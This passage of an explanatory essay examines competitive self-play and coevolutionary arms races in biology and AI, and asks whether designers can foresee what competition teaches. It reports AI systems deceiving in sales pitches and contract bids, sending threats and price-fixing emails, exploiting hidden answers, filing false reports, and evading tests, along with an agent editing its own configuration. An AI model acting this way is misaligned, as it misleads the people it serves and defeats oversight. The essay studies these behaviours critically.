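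A model trained with R-Zero scored almost as well as one trained on human-labelled mathematics problems, but did worse on six of ten tests. Training with R-Zero first and then on the human-labelled problems gave a score 2.35 points higher than training on those problems alone.

Software repair allows a cleaner test of whether problems need to keep changing. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a model plants bugs in real software and learns to fix them. Some of its failed repairs become new bugs. Training this way worked better than training only on bugs from earlier rounds, so a bug-setter that kept adapting had some benefit. The instructions also mattered, since the model planted mostly superficial one-line bugs when given a simple prompt.

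### Judges that develop along with the agents

Computers can check proofs and programs, but many tasks have no automatic test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets AI judges improve alongside the agents they assess. The agents are programs that call a language model, and the system edits these programs without changing the model.

The system keeps one judge for a period while possible replacements develop. It tests the replacements on work that already has a reliable verdict, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. If a replacement does better, it takes over, and the system deletes the scores that depended on the old judge. This checks the judges against verdicts from outside the arms race, which R-Zero's voting does not do.

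In programming, where tests also check the results, the system's best agent solved 82.1% of new tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. An agent from a similar search without a changing judge solved 75.0%. Both agents used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at a setting that limits its reasoning. The same model in a basic program solved 68.8% at that setting and 83.0% when it reasoned for longer, so more reasoning helped about as much as the evolved program did.

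The results for writing scientific papers are harder to interpret. The average acceptance rate rose from 21.8% to 38.8% at a similar search cost, but all four reviewers were AI systems, and one accepted 2% of the new papers while another accepted 81%. In proof writing, the agents did no better than the comparison search at a similar cost. A longer search found an agent with a higher average score, but the difference was within the margin of error.

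These experiments also show how a judge and a writer can help each other without producing better work. A reviewer from the comparison search accepted AI-written papers between 1.4 and 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues countered this by saving the AI papers that each replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarding later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and agreed with the human verdicts 80% of the time, but it was less accurate overall than the more lenient reviewer.

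Environments can adapt in a similar way. In *COvolve* (Sygkounas and Hazra, 2026), a language model writes both the test environments and the programs that act in them, for tasks such as driving and navigating mazes. New environments target weaknesses in the current programs. To avoid forgetting, the final agent draws on a mixture of programs that can also handle earlier environments, as in response oracles. The environments became more complex, though people still chose the kinds of task.

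### What leading laboratories have disclosed

According to Bailey and colleagues, Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof trains on extra problems written by a Gemini model while it works on a hard theorem, but the Gemini model stays fixed. Only AlphaProof improves, so this is not an arms race.

We can infer little from that about the general-purpose models of 2026. The Red Queen Gödel Machine uses GPT-6 Astra after it has been trained, so its results don't show whether competition between models was part of that training. Most of the other experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and in those experiments competition often added only a few points. The market for training tasks that Barber and Denain describe suggests that, at least in 2025, leading companies still relied heavily on problems designed by people.

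## How brains and self-play compare, and why some races stop

The races described so far differ in what they reward, what resources skill requires, and whether old opponents still matter. These differences help explain how each race ended.

| Competitors | Reward | Cost of skill | Memory of past opponents | New ability | How the race ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early humans (if there was a race) | Surviving children | Energy, harder births | Partly, through culture | General intelligence | Unknown |
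| Newts and garter snakes | Survival and offspring | Weaker muscles in very resistant snakes | In effect, since resistance to strong poison also covers weak poison | Eating highly toxic prey | Snakes escaped in some places |
| *P. fluorescens* and phage Φ2 | Offspring | Poorer surface molecules, slower phage growth | Only while broad resistance pays | Wider resistance and infectivity | Escalation, then fluctuation |
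| Avida hosts and parasites | Copies | Slower copying | Yes, in the parasites' genes | Harder logic functions | The list of functions set a ceiling |
| Hiders and seekers | Points for staying hidden or for seeing | None in the score | Partly, since new defences include old ones | Forts, ramps, box surfing | Six stages, with no more expected |
| Go programs | Winning | None in the score | No pool in AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero | Play far above human level | Training ended, and KataGo kept a blind spot |
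| AlphaStar's league | Mainly winning | None in the score | Yes, almost 900 players | Play above 99.8% of ranked humans | Training ended after 44 days |
| Core War programs | Surviving and killing | None in the score, but a limit of 100 instructions | Yes, earlier winners | Beating unfamiliar programs | Change slowed over 20 rounds |
| R-Zero's Challenger and Solver | Middling difficulty; agreement with a vote | None in the score | No | Somewhat better mathematics | Accuracy peaked, then fell |

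Animals, bacteria and Avida's programs use their own resources to support their skills, whereas researchers supply the computation that a Go program uses. The resources that skills require therefore help to explain why bacteria stopped escalating, but not why R-Zero's accuracy fell. Keeping past winners as opponents doesn't guarantee a long race, since Core War programs that faced every earlier winner still changed less and less.

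### How far the comparison with brains holds

Much of the hope that self-play could produce general ability rests on the idea that an arms race produced the human brain. The evidence for that idea is weak, so even if self-play worked exactly like evolution, the brain would support only a weak conclusion about machines. The two processes also differ, although some of the differences favour machines.

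Leibo and colleagues call both evolving species and learning agents "adaptive units", because many of the same principles apply to both. The comparison works well for the structure of a contest. Strategies in a rock-paper-scissors contest can cycle whether the players are bacteria or neural networks, so findings about cycles in one can reasonably carry over to the other.

Brain evolution and self-play are less alike in what competition changes. Genes affect how large a brain grows and how readily it learns, but they don't contain a person's knowledge of how to form an alliance. Self-play changes a network's parameters, which hold the skill itself, and usually leaves the network the same size. It is therefore closer to a lifetime of practice than to the evolution of a larger brain. A superhuman Go program shows that competition can make a learner highly skilled, but does not show that it can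 produce one that learns better.

An evolving population also contains many variants at once, so a type that does badly today may survive in small numbers. A single network has no such reserve, so forgetting is probably a greater danger for self-play than it was for human ancestors.

The difference in reward weakens the analogy most. Natural selection favours any trait that leads to more surviving offspring. If rivalry led to a larger brain that also helped an animal find water, the animal benefited from both uses, and selection could favour general ability even though rivals had started the growth. A Go program gets the same reward for a win whether or not its skills are useful elsewhere. Any transfer to other tasks is a by-product, which may be why agents that had built shelters in hide-and-seek were no better at building one as a separate task.

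Size is less of a burden for a network than for a brain. A network doesn't have to fit through a birth canal, and its designers can enlarge it without lowering its score. A self-play race could therefore continue well past the point at which a brain stops being worth the energy it uses. But this energy use may also have helped to make brains general, because an organ that needs so much energy has to be useful much of the time. A network that isn't penalised for using computation can go on collecting skills that work only in one game.

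Opponents differ too. Early humans competed within a breeding population, so most of their rivals had roughly similar ability, as in self-play. But those rivals had different histories and could change sides. A program that plays itself always faces an opponent with the same blind spots, as KataGo did. AlphaStar's league had more variety, but its agents still had no use for allies. We can therefore learn little from two-player contests with one winner about whether the need to manage allies made humans cleverer.

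The remaining difference is culture, which Leibo and colleagues credit with keeping human competition from cycling through the same strategies. They add that a large population protects knowledge from accidents, such as the death of the only master of a craft. A pool of past opponents partly does the same for self-play, but it preserves only players to beat, whereas a culture also preserves recipes, tools and explanations that people can use for other purposes. Pretrained language models start with a lot of this material, so experiments with them test what competition adds to an existing culture, not whether competition could have created one.

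### When one side gets too far ahead

Computer scientists have studied failed arms races since the 1990s. In 1990 Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order. Hillis also evolved the lists used to test them, rather than choosing lists at random, and rewarded lists that the networks failed to sort. This produced much better networks and attracted wide interest, as Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021) recount in *Substitution of the Fittest*. But researchers soon found that such races often stall.

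In 2001 Watson and Pollack showed that a race can fail even in a simple game where each player is a number and the larger number wins. In Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge's version, a player is a string of 100 binary digits, and its number is the count of ones. Two populations of 25, called hosts and parasites, start with all zeros. Each player meets five opponents, and those that win more often are more likely to reproduce. Each digit has a 0.5% chance of mutating in each generation.

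When a mutated digit was equally likely to become a one or a zero, both populations reached 100, although mutation alone would have taken them only to about 50. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge then favored the parasites by making a mutated digit become a one 75% of the time in parasites but only 25% of the time in hosts. Both sides improved at first but then stopped driving each other's improvement, a failure that researchers call disengagement.

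Suppose, for example, that three hosts have 58, 60 and 62 ones, three parasites have 61, 65 and 70, and every host plays every parasite. The host with 62 beats the parasite with 61, and the hosts win no other games. Selection can favor the best host only because the weakest parasite is present. But selection also works against that parasite, because it won only two games while the others won all three.

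Suppose the next parasites have 65, 67 and 69 ones and the next hosts have 57, 60 and 63. Every host now loses every game. A host with 63 ones has no better chance of reproducing than one with 57, and all the parasites have the same perfect score. Selection stops on both sides, leaving only mutation. If a population's average is a₀ when contact ends, its expected average t generations later is

L + (a₀ − L) × 0.995^t,

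where L is the level to which mutation alone leads, 25 for hosts and 75 for parasites. After 100 generations, the hosts' average has fallen from 60 to about 46 and the parasites' has risen from 67 to about 70. After 500, the averages are about 28 and 74. The hosts have lost most of the ability that the race gave them, and the parasites have gained a little for reasons unrelated to the race.

One remedy is to pay the leading side less for total victory. In Cartlidge and Bullock's "reduced virulence" method, a parasite that wins a share x of its games has fitness

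2x/v − x²/v²,

where the experimenter sets v between 0.5 and 1. With v = 0.75, the parasite that won two of its three games has a fitness of 0.99, and the undefeated parasites have 0.89. Selection now favours the parasite that revealed which host was best. With v = 0.5, the formula becomes 4x(1 − x), which has the same shape as the p(1 − p) that makes half-solved problems the most informative for language models. At that setting, however, parasites do best by winning only half their games, so they have little reason to pull ahead and push the hosts further.

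Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge's own method needs no such setting. When the gap in success between the populations grows, it replaces some of the leading population's best players with its worst, and some of the losing population's worst players with its best. In their tests, it found good solutions about as well as existing methods and was better at keeping the populations in contact.

Snakes that have escaped the newts have also lost contact with their rivals, though the drawbacks of resistance could eventually restore it. In the number game, a lead has no drawbacks, so only chance can restore contact.

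### Cycling and stable mediocrity

Cycling is harder to notice than lost contact, because both sides may keep winning about half their games. In the 1990s, Cliff and Miller evolved simulated pursuers and evaders, then tested the best individual of each generation against the best opponents from every earlier generation, much like the time-shift tests on bacteria and phages. If the two sides are cycling, the results alternate between good and bad as the opponents get older.

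A competitor that beats past opponents can still lose to new ones, as KataGo did. Simione and Nolfi (2019) therefore distinguish progress against current competitors (local), past ones (historical) and new ones (global). They wrote that competitive coevolution experiments had not yet shown long-term global progress, and that populations most often kept abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies. That is too pessimistic about competitive learning in general, since AlphaZero had already beaten Stockfish without training against it.

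In 1997, Rosin and Belew introduced the "hall of fame", an early pool of past opponents. It keeps the best individual of every generation, so testing becomes slower as the pool grows. Later methods keep only a selection of past players.

A race can also settle into a state that suits both sides but in which neither learns anything, which Ficici and Pollack called a mediocre stable state. Suppose a question setter is rewarded most when a solver answers half its questions correctly. If the setter asks how a fair coin will land, the solver is right half the time whatever it does. The setter then has the highest possible reward, and neither can do better by changing alone. Absolute Zero blocks this particular strategy by checking that a program gives the same result when run twice.

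Ficici and Pollack tried a more general solution with three populations, in which one sets problems for the other two. A setter scores higher when its problems are easy for the "friendly" solvers and hard for the "hostile" ones. A coin toss would score poorly because it is no easier for one group than for the other. The setter therefore has to find problems that some ability helps to solve, although that ability could be narrow.

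*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) attributes cycling and loss of contact to the lack of a fixed but steadily improving standard of comparison. When opponents change, an individual's score and even its rank can change although the individual has stayed the same. This explains well what goes wrong in the number game and in rock-paper-scissors. A standard that keeps improving is hard to find, because a pool of past opponents contains only what the race has already produced, and human judges or test problems bring in knowledge from outside the race.

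### Costs and exhausted games

A better standard of comparison doesn't help when the drawbacks of further skill outweigh its benefits, as in the simple cost model. Self-play instead ends when researchers stop paying for computation, whether or not the agents have anything left to learn. Even a long pause in progress doesn't prove that the agents have finished learning, as the late discovery of box surfing showed.

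*Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007) describes an earlier simulation in which an arms race eventually stopped. Each species had some of the features on a fixed list, and these features determined how much one species preyed on another. Predation led species to accumulate more features than they would have by chance, but this growth stopped because the model could not create new features. The paper proposes a different model, Foodchain, with the potential for open-ended growth.

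Enlarging the game, the kind of test Channon recommends, can reveal such a limit. But it would not help two populations that had lost contact, because neither side's scores would show which changes were improvements.

### Whether arms races need cooperation and culture

In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that competition alone will not produce what they call compounding innovation, a process in which using existing skills keeps creating new experience and new skills build on old ones. In their view, agents in purely competitive two-player games get too little new experience because fewer strategies are worthwhile at high skill.

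Larger populations help by making popular strategies less rewarding. Leibo and colleagues describe a method called Malthusian reinforcement learning, in which groups of agents grow when they succeed. Growth increases competition for the same resources, which pushes agents to look for new ones. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think this approach is limited, because agents that only compete often can't reach solutions that require several of them to change together.

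Lasting relationships make some of those solutions possible. Agents that recognise one another can return favours, punish cheats and copy a successful neighbour. But when discovering something is much harder than copying it, most agents will copy, and soon there will be little new to copy. Groups can also change incentives so that members benefit from cooperating. But as members become more dependent on the group, they often become simpler. Ants and other highly social insects, for example, have specialised castes with reduced brains.

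Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues see human culture as the exception. Language lets people spread knowledge across many brains and pass it on, so a group can know more than any one brain could hold. People can also move between groups and don't become parts of a single organism. The researchers propose combining all these processes in AI, building in some and letting others emerge.

The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. Particular additions can help AI systems with particular tasks. For example, AlphaStar trained against varied opponents, and another program reached human level at the negotiation game Diplomacy by combining strategic reasoning with a language model. Agents trained by reinforcement learning have also learned to follow a more knowledgeable agent through a maze. The only example of the whole combination is human history, in which competition, cooperation and culture developed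 together, so we can't tell from it which of them were necessary.

The best reply is that the game sets the limit, not competition itself. Strategies may narrow near perfect play, but a learner can improve for a very long time before reaching it. Leibo, who worked on both papers, and colleagues had argued in 2019 that self-play seemed able to keep generating innovations in games as large as Go and chess. Competition in a richer world might keep generating them for even longer. A race can also be useful without escalating, as Wagner and colleagues found with Avida's prey.

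This reply is persuasive about how long competition can last, but less persuasive about what agents learn from it. Go is an enormous game, yet it took an opponent with a different aim to find the ring attack. The 200 rounds of theorem proving also relied on problems that people had chosen. These cases support a weaker version of Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues' claim, in which competition needs a varied population or an outside source of problems, but not necessarily cooperation or a culture of the agents' own. A direct test would add copying, alliances and inherited knowledge one at a time to the same competitive world, using the same amount of computation each time. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues report no such experiment.

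## Can designers say in advance what competition will teach?

Designers of competitive training set the reward and the rules of the environment, but not the skills agents learn or the aims they end up with. In hide-and-seek, OpenAI's researchers decided how agents earned points and what happened when they gripped a box. They did not choose box surfing or write a trained seeker's aims into the program. Designers also control the environment only partly, because each agent's surroundings include opponents that keep learning.

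Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) draw a similar distinction in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* between the designer's ideal objective, the explicit incentives that the algorithm rewards, and the agent incentives, which are the drives of the resulting agents. Biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, yet it produced human intelligence. It also gave people drives such as hunger and sexual desire, which once led reliably to more offspring. People now use contraception, and in rich countries more people die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation.

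In ordinary training, designers usually reward the goal directly, such as accuracy in a classifier. In a system meant to keep inventing, the reward is closer to a guess about which conditions will lead to useful inventions. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of such a system to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but does not choose the products.

### Measuring whether competition outpaces its designers

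Designers fall behind if competition produces new behaviours faster than they can deal with them. Designers can foresee a behaviour before training, detect it once it appears, or rule it out by changing the game. Suppose a race produces ten new behaviours a month, and the designers foresee four and have time to find and assess five others. One behaviour a month then goes unexamined, which leaves a backlog of 24 after two years. If the race slows to nine new behaviours a month, the backlog stops growing.

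The researchers did not foresee the last two stages of hide-and-seek, but they could apparently detect them by watching the games. Six stages in several hundred million games were also few enough to track. Problems are harder to detect when ordinary play never exposes them, as with the hidden weaknesses of Go programs.

A fair test of foresight would require designers to write down their predictions before training. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of stories about unexpected results, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) warn that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know about it.

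### Why a check can go out of date

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that a system which keeps changing cannot pass a safety test once and for all. Let R(t, T) be the harm that an observer who has seen the system's output up to time t expects from its output at a later time T. Let ε be the most harm that is acceptable. A safety check at time t is unreliable if there are later times T < T′ with

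R(t, T) ≤ ε but R(t, T′) > ε.

In this kind of failure, the system's output looks acceptable for a while, but something it produces later does not. This definition does not show how often the failure happens. A program could keep inventing surprising chess openings for years without harming anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty alone does not imply a drift away from human values.

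Another reported case involved no rival. An AI agent called OpenClaw scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Any system that can alter itself may therefore develop behaviour that its tests did not cover, and competition adds a steady reason to change.

An agent that practises alone can exploit mistakes in its reward or its simulator. Competition also lets it exploit its opponent's mistakes. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 student tournament of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One evolved program learned to place a mark extremely far away, which it would have had no reason to learn without an opponent. The opposing programs enlarged their record of the board to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, and so lost the game.

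Opponents can also make deception worthwhile. In another of the stories, researchers rewarded small robots for finding food and avoiding poison, and gave them a blue light to signal with. When some robots evolved to treat blue as a sign of food, competitors evolved to light up next to the poison. In other experiments, the researchers expected competing robots to keep their lights off, but some still lit up at the food and drove behind it, where the others could not see them.

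### Selling, campaigning and posting

Researchers have recently looked for similar effects in language models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two eight-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, read both messages, explained their reactions and chose one. The model then learned to imitate the message that most of them chose. In a second version of the training, called text feedback, it also learned to predict their reactions.

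El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 new items for each task and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. These are the results for text feedback, with the gain measured in percentage points above an even split against the untrained model:

| Task and harm | Model | Gain in win rate | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
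| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou measured five kinds of harm under two training methods, and harm rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. The harm was often subtle. For example, one pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. The gains in persuasiveness also held with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

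Some of the headline figures suggest a closer link than the data support. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The method that produced the sales gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, which is less than the variation between repeated measurements. The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, populist language and misrepresentation still increased, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

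Competition may also explain little of this. Both messages in each training pair came from the same model, and no rival adapted to it, so the experiment was not an arms race. A model that learned from audience ratings of single messages might have changed in the same way. The experiment is still good evidence that rewarding a model for pleasing an audience can make it less honest.

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language models bid against each other for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder was given its real costs and abilities, while the client, played by GPT-4o, received only the bidders' claims. After a session, a bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. When the original instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% after one revision. The share of its turns containing a deceptive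 claim rose from 64% to 78%. Both measures rose for all six models.

These agents learned from the contest only to deceive more often and more successfully, since every model had already deceived in at least 84% of sessions. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but a single revision cannot show that it holds out against rival strategies over time, as the term requires.

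A longer contest showed no escalation. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 13 models that ran competing vending machine businesses for a simulated year, with no instructions about honesty. Of the 2,583 emails the models sent one another, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. The odds that an agent would send such an email were 1.65 times as high after it received one from the same competitor. This retaliation could drive an arms race, but the odds of sending such an email fell by about 10% with every 30 simulated days.

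### What designers still control

Designers choose the environment, the opponents and when to stop. Avida's hosts never performed a function that wasn't on Avida's list, and a hide-and-seek agent cannot learn to lie in a game without language. Designers have the most control in a closed simulation. An agent that can send email or change its own files has too many possible actions for its designer to list.

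The skills that agents learn from competition are also often too narrow to be much use elsewhere. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) describes a training run in which an agent won 97–100% of its recent self-play games at a stage when it seemed to be learning well. Against an opponent that moved at random, it won 12.6%. This run left out one part of the training method, and the full method produced an agent that won 77.1% against the random opponent. Deception may be an exception. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, strategies that Gemini and Qwen had developed in one scenario, with encouragement to deceive, won every contract in nine new scenarios.

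Learning systems also surprise their designers when there are no opponents, which is a further argument against the worry. Most of the 32 stories of surprise that Lehman and colleagues chose from 90 submissions involve no opponents. When Sims first rewarded simulated creatures for speed, they grew tall and fell over instead of learning to walk. An evolved computer program got a perfect score by deleting the files that held the correct answers. Another evolved program found a previously unknown bug in the video game Q\*bert and raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

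The collection shows that surprises can happen without competition, but it cannot show whether competition makes them more common. The editors picked the best stories, and nobody knows how many of the field's experiments had opponents.

Language models also find loopholes without competitors. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played series of ten Wordle games that contained a hidden way to see the answer. Three used it, often only after several games, and a model that had used it once almost always did so again. In single-agent runs in *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten models chose harmful memes an average of 14.8 percentage points more often when their economic survival was at stake.

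More rivals do not necessarily lead to more abuse. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), fine-tuned agents abused a system for reporting misconduct by filing false reports, at about the same rate whether there were 16, 32 or 64 agents. One explanation in the paper is that the abuse benefited agents whenever it was possible, however strong the competition.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments trained the same system both alone and against opponents and then counted the unforeseen behaviours in each case. Several came close but measured something else. Li and colleagues compared 12 models running businesses alone and in competition. Average profit was $3,076 alone and $1,447 with competitors, but the comparison did not cover dishonesty. *CoMaTrack* (2026) compared agents that learned to follow a moving target from examples, by practising alone, or by practising against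 opponents. Those that practised against opponents tracked best and had very few collisions, as their designers wanted.

The older experiments also leave the question open. In Avida, parasites led hosts to evolve only functions that the designers had listed. Baker and colleagues compared competition with curiosity by testing which agents developed useful skills, not which ones surprised people more.

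In some systems, the competitive part of the reward may hardly matter. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, rewarding the model that plants bugs according to how often the solver fixed them worked barely better than rewarding it only for valid bugs. The two roles still learned together, so this result does not show what would have happened without an adapting partner.

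A proper test could borrow the design of Zaman and colleagues' parasite experiments. One group of agents would train alone, another against opponents that never change, and a third against opponents that adapt, all with the same amount of computation. The designers would first list the behaviours they expected. Reviewers who did not know which group an agent came from would then look for behaviours not on the list. If the agents with fixed opponents produced as many unexpected behaviours as those with adapting ones, the arms race itself would not be the cause of them.

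### New means to an old end

An unforeseen skill is not evidence of an unforeseen aim. Box surfing surprised OpenAI's researchers, but it helped seekers see the hiders, which is exactly what the reward encouraged. Researchers can discover an agent's aims only by putting it in situations where its possible aims would lead to different actions.

Training often fails to provide situations that distinguish the intended ability from a shortcut. Lehman and colleagues describe evolved networks that seemed to have learned to tell food from poison, but were ignoring the objects and eating every second item. This worked perfectly because the experimenters had always presented food and poison alternately. As long as the order stayed the same, the networks behaved just as they would have if they could recognise poison.

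The bidding experiment shows why deliberate deception need not mean that a model has a new goal. After Gemini revised its strategy without guidance, its written reflections indicated an explicit decision to deceive in 80% of its turns. But winning the contract was the only goal the experimenters had given the bidders, and deception was a way to achieve it. *MemeEconomy* concludes that economic pressure changes a model's goals. Its results would also fit a model that keeps the goals in its instructions and treats survival as more urgent than before.

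It is often unclear whether the agents meant to deceive in the vending machine emails. Li and colleagues could read summaries of the agents' reasoning in 218 cases, and these confirmed a bad intention in only 33. The true number may be higher, since summaries leave things out. Ignorance is unlikely to explain all the rest, because agents that made false claims about payments had usually looked at their bank records within the previous simulated day.

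Unforeseen aims can also arise without any new skill. When food became plentiful in rich countries, hunger led many people to overeat, although nobody had to learn a new way of eating. Counting new behaviours therefore measures only part of what designers might fail to predict.

### Closing loopholes one at a time

Designers usually respond to an unwanted behaviour by changing the reward or repairing the simulator. This often works, but the first repair may lead to another unwanted behaviour. Lehman and colleagues describe a researcher named Krcah who wanted creatures that jumped, and rewarded them for raising their centre of gravity. Some became tall towers that did not move. Krcah then rewarded the height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground. Creatures evolved with a heavy head on a long pole, and they fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air.

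Repeated checks have a similar weakness, because a system can adapt to them. The biologist Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying during it. When Ofria made the test's inputs as varied as those of the normal environment, the organisms began to use their faster methods only some of the time, so some of them passed. Ofria solved this by measuring copying speed in the normal environment and comparing it with that of the organism's ancestors.

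The test had in effect become another opponent, because it decided which organisms survived. A check that only informs researchers puts less direct pressure on a system to hide its abilities, but some of that pressure returns if they keep adjusting the training until the system passes.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) measured how well such countermeasures work. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the designer intended. They examined 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments, and their methods reduced the frequency of reward hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled tests. They expect more difficulty in practice, partly because systems adapt to the countermeasures.

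Remedies designed for competing language models have had mixed results. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, false reports made a simple version of the reporting system ineffective. Ying and colleagues encouraged some bidders to revise their strategies towards honesty. These agents could still win, and they made deceptive claims in a smaller share of their turns, about 40% for some models. But Gemini and Kimi made more than five deceptive claims per session after these revisions, compared with fewer than four when they revised freely. The paper interprets the higher number as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, although it defines the measure as a count of deceptive claims. Honest strategies also transferred less well to new scenarios, where Qwen's won 67% of contracts.

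### Limiting the arena and rehearsing the race

Another approach is to restrict what a system can do or learn. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected their election task. They found no comparable restriction on sales or social media. Such a ban is easy to enforce but covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

Sheth and colleagues suggest broader limits, such as keeping a system's exploration close to behaviour known to be safe, or capping how much more complex each new output may be. They also propose tests that change as the system changes, and overseers that learn alongside it. These proposals do not yet have experimental results. Limits on exploration would also rule out some of the discoveries that make open-ended systems attractive. An overseer that learns would itself be in an arms race with the system and could fall behind.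 One partial safeguard is to check the overseer against outside evidence, as the Red Queen Gödel Machine does with its judges.

Supporters of open-ended AI also accept that it needs such safeguards. Hughes and colleagues call solutions to these problems "minimum specifications" for any system worth building. Sheth and colleagues note that open-ended methods can also help with safety by generating varied attacks that expose weaknesses before real opponents do.

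Ecoffet and colleagues proposed an experiment to test how predictable such systems are. Researchers would stop a run partway, copy it several times, continue each copy with different random numbers and measure how far the results diverge. Some existing results suggest a degree of predictability. A second team's hide-and-seek agents went through the same first four stages as OpenAI's, and separate lines of Core War programs came to behave more alike. Designers may therefore be able to use trial runs to predict what competition will teach, even when they can't work it out by reasoning.

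The details are less predictable. When larger rewards led Avida populations to evolve the hardest function, each population performed it differently, using between 17 and 43 instructions. A trial run also has to last as long as the real one, or it may miss a late discovery like box surfing.
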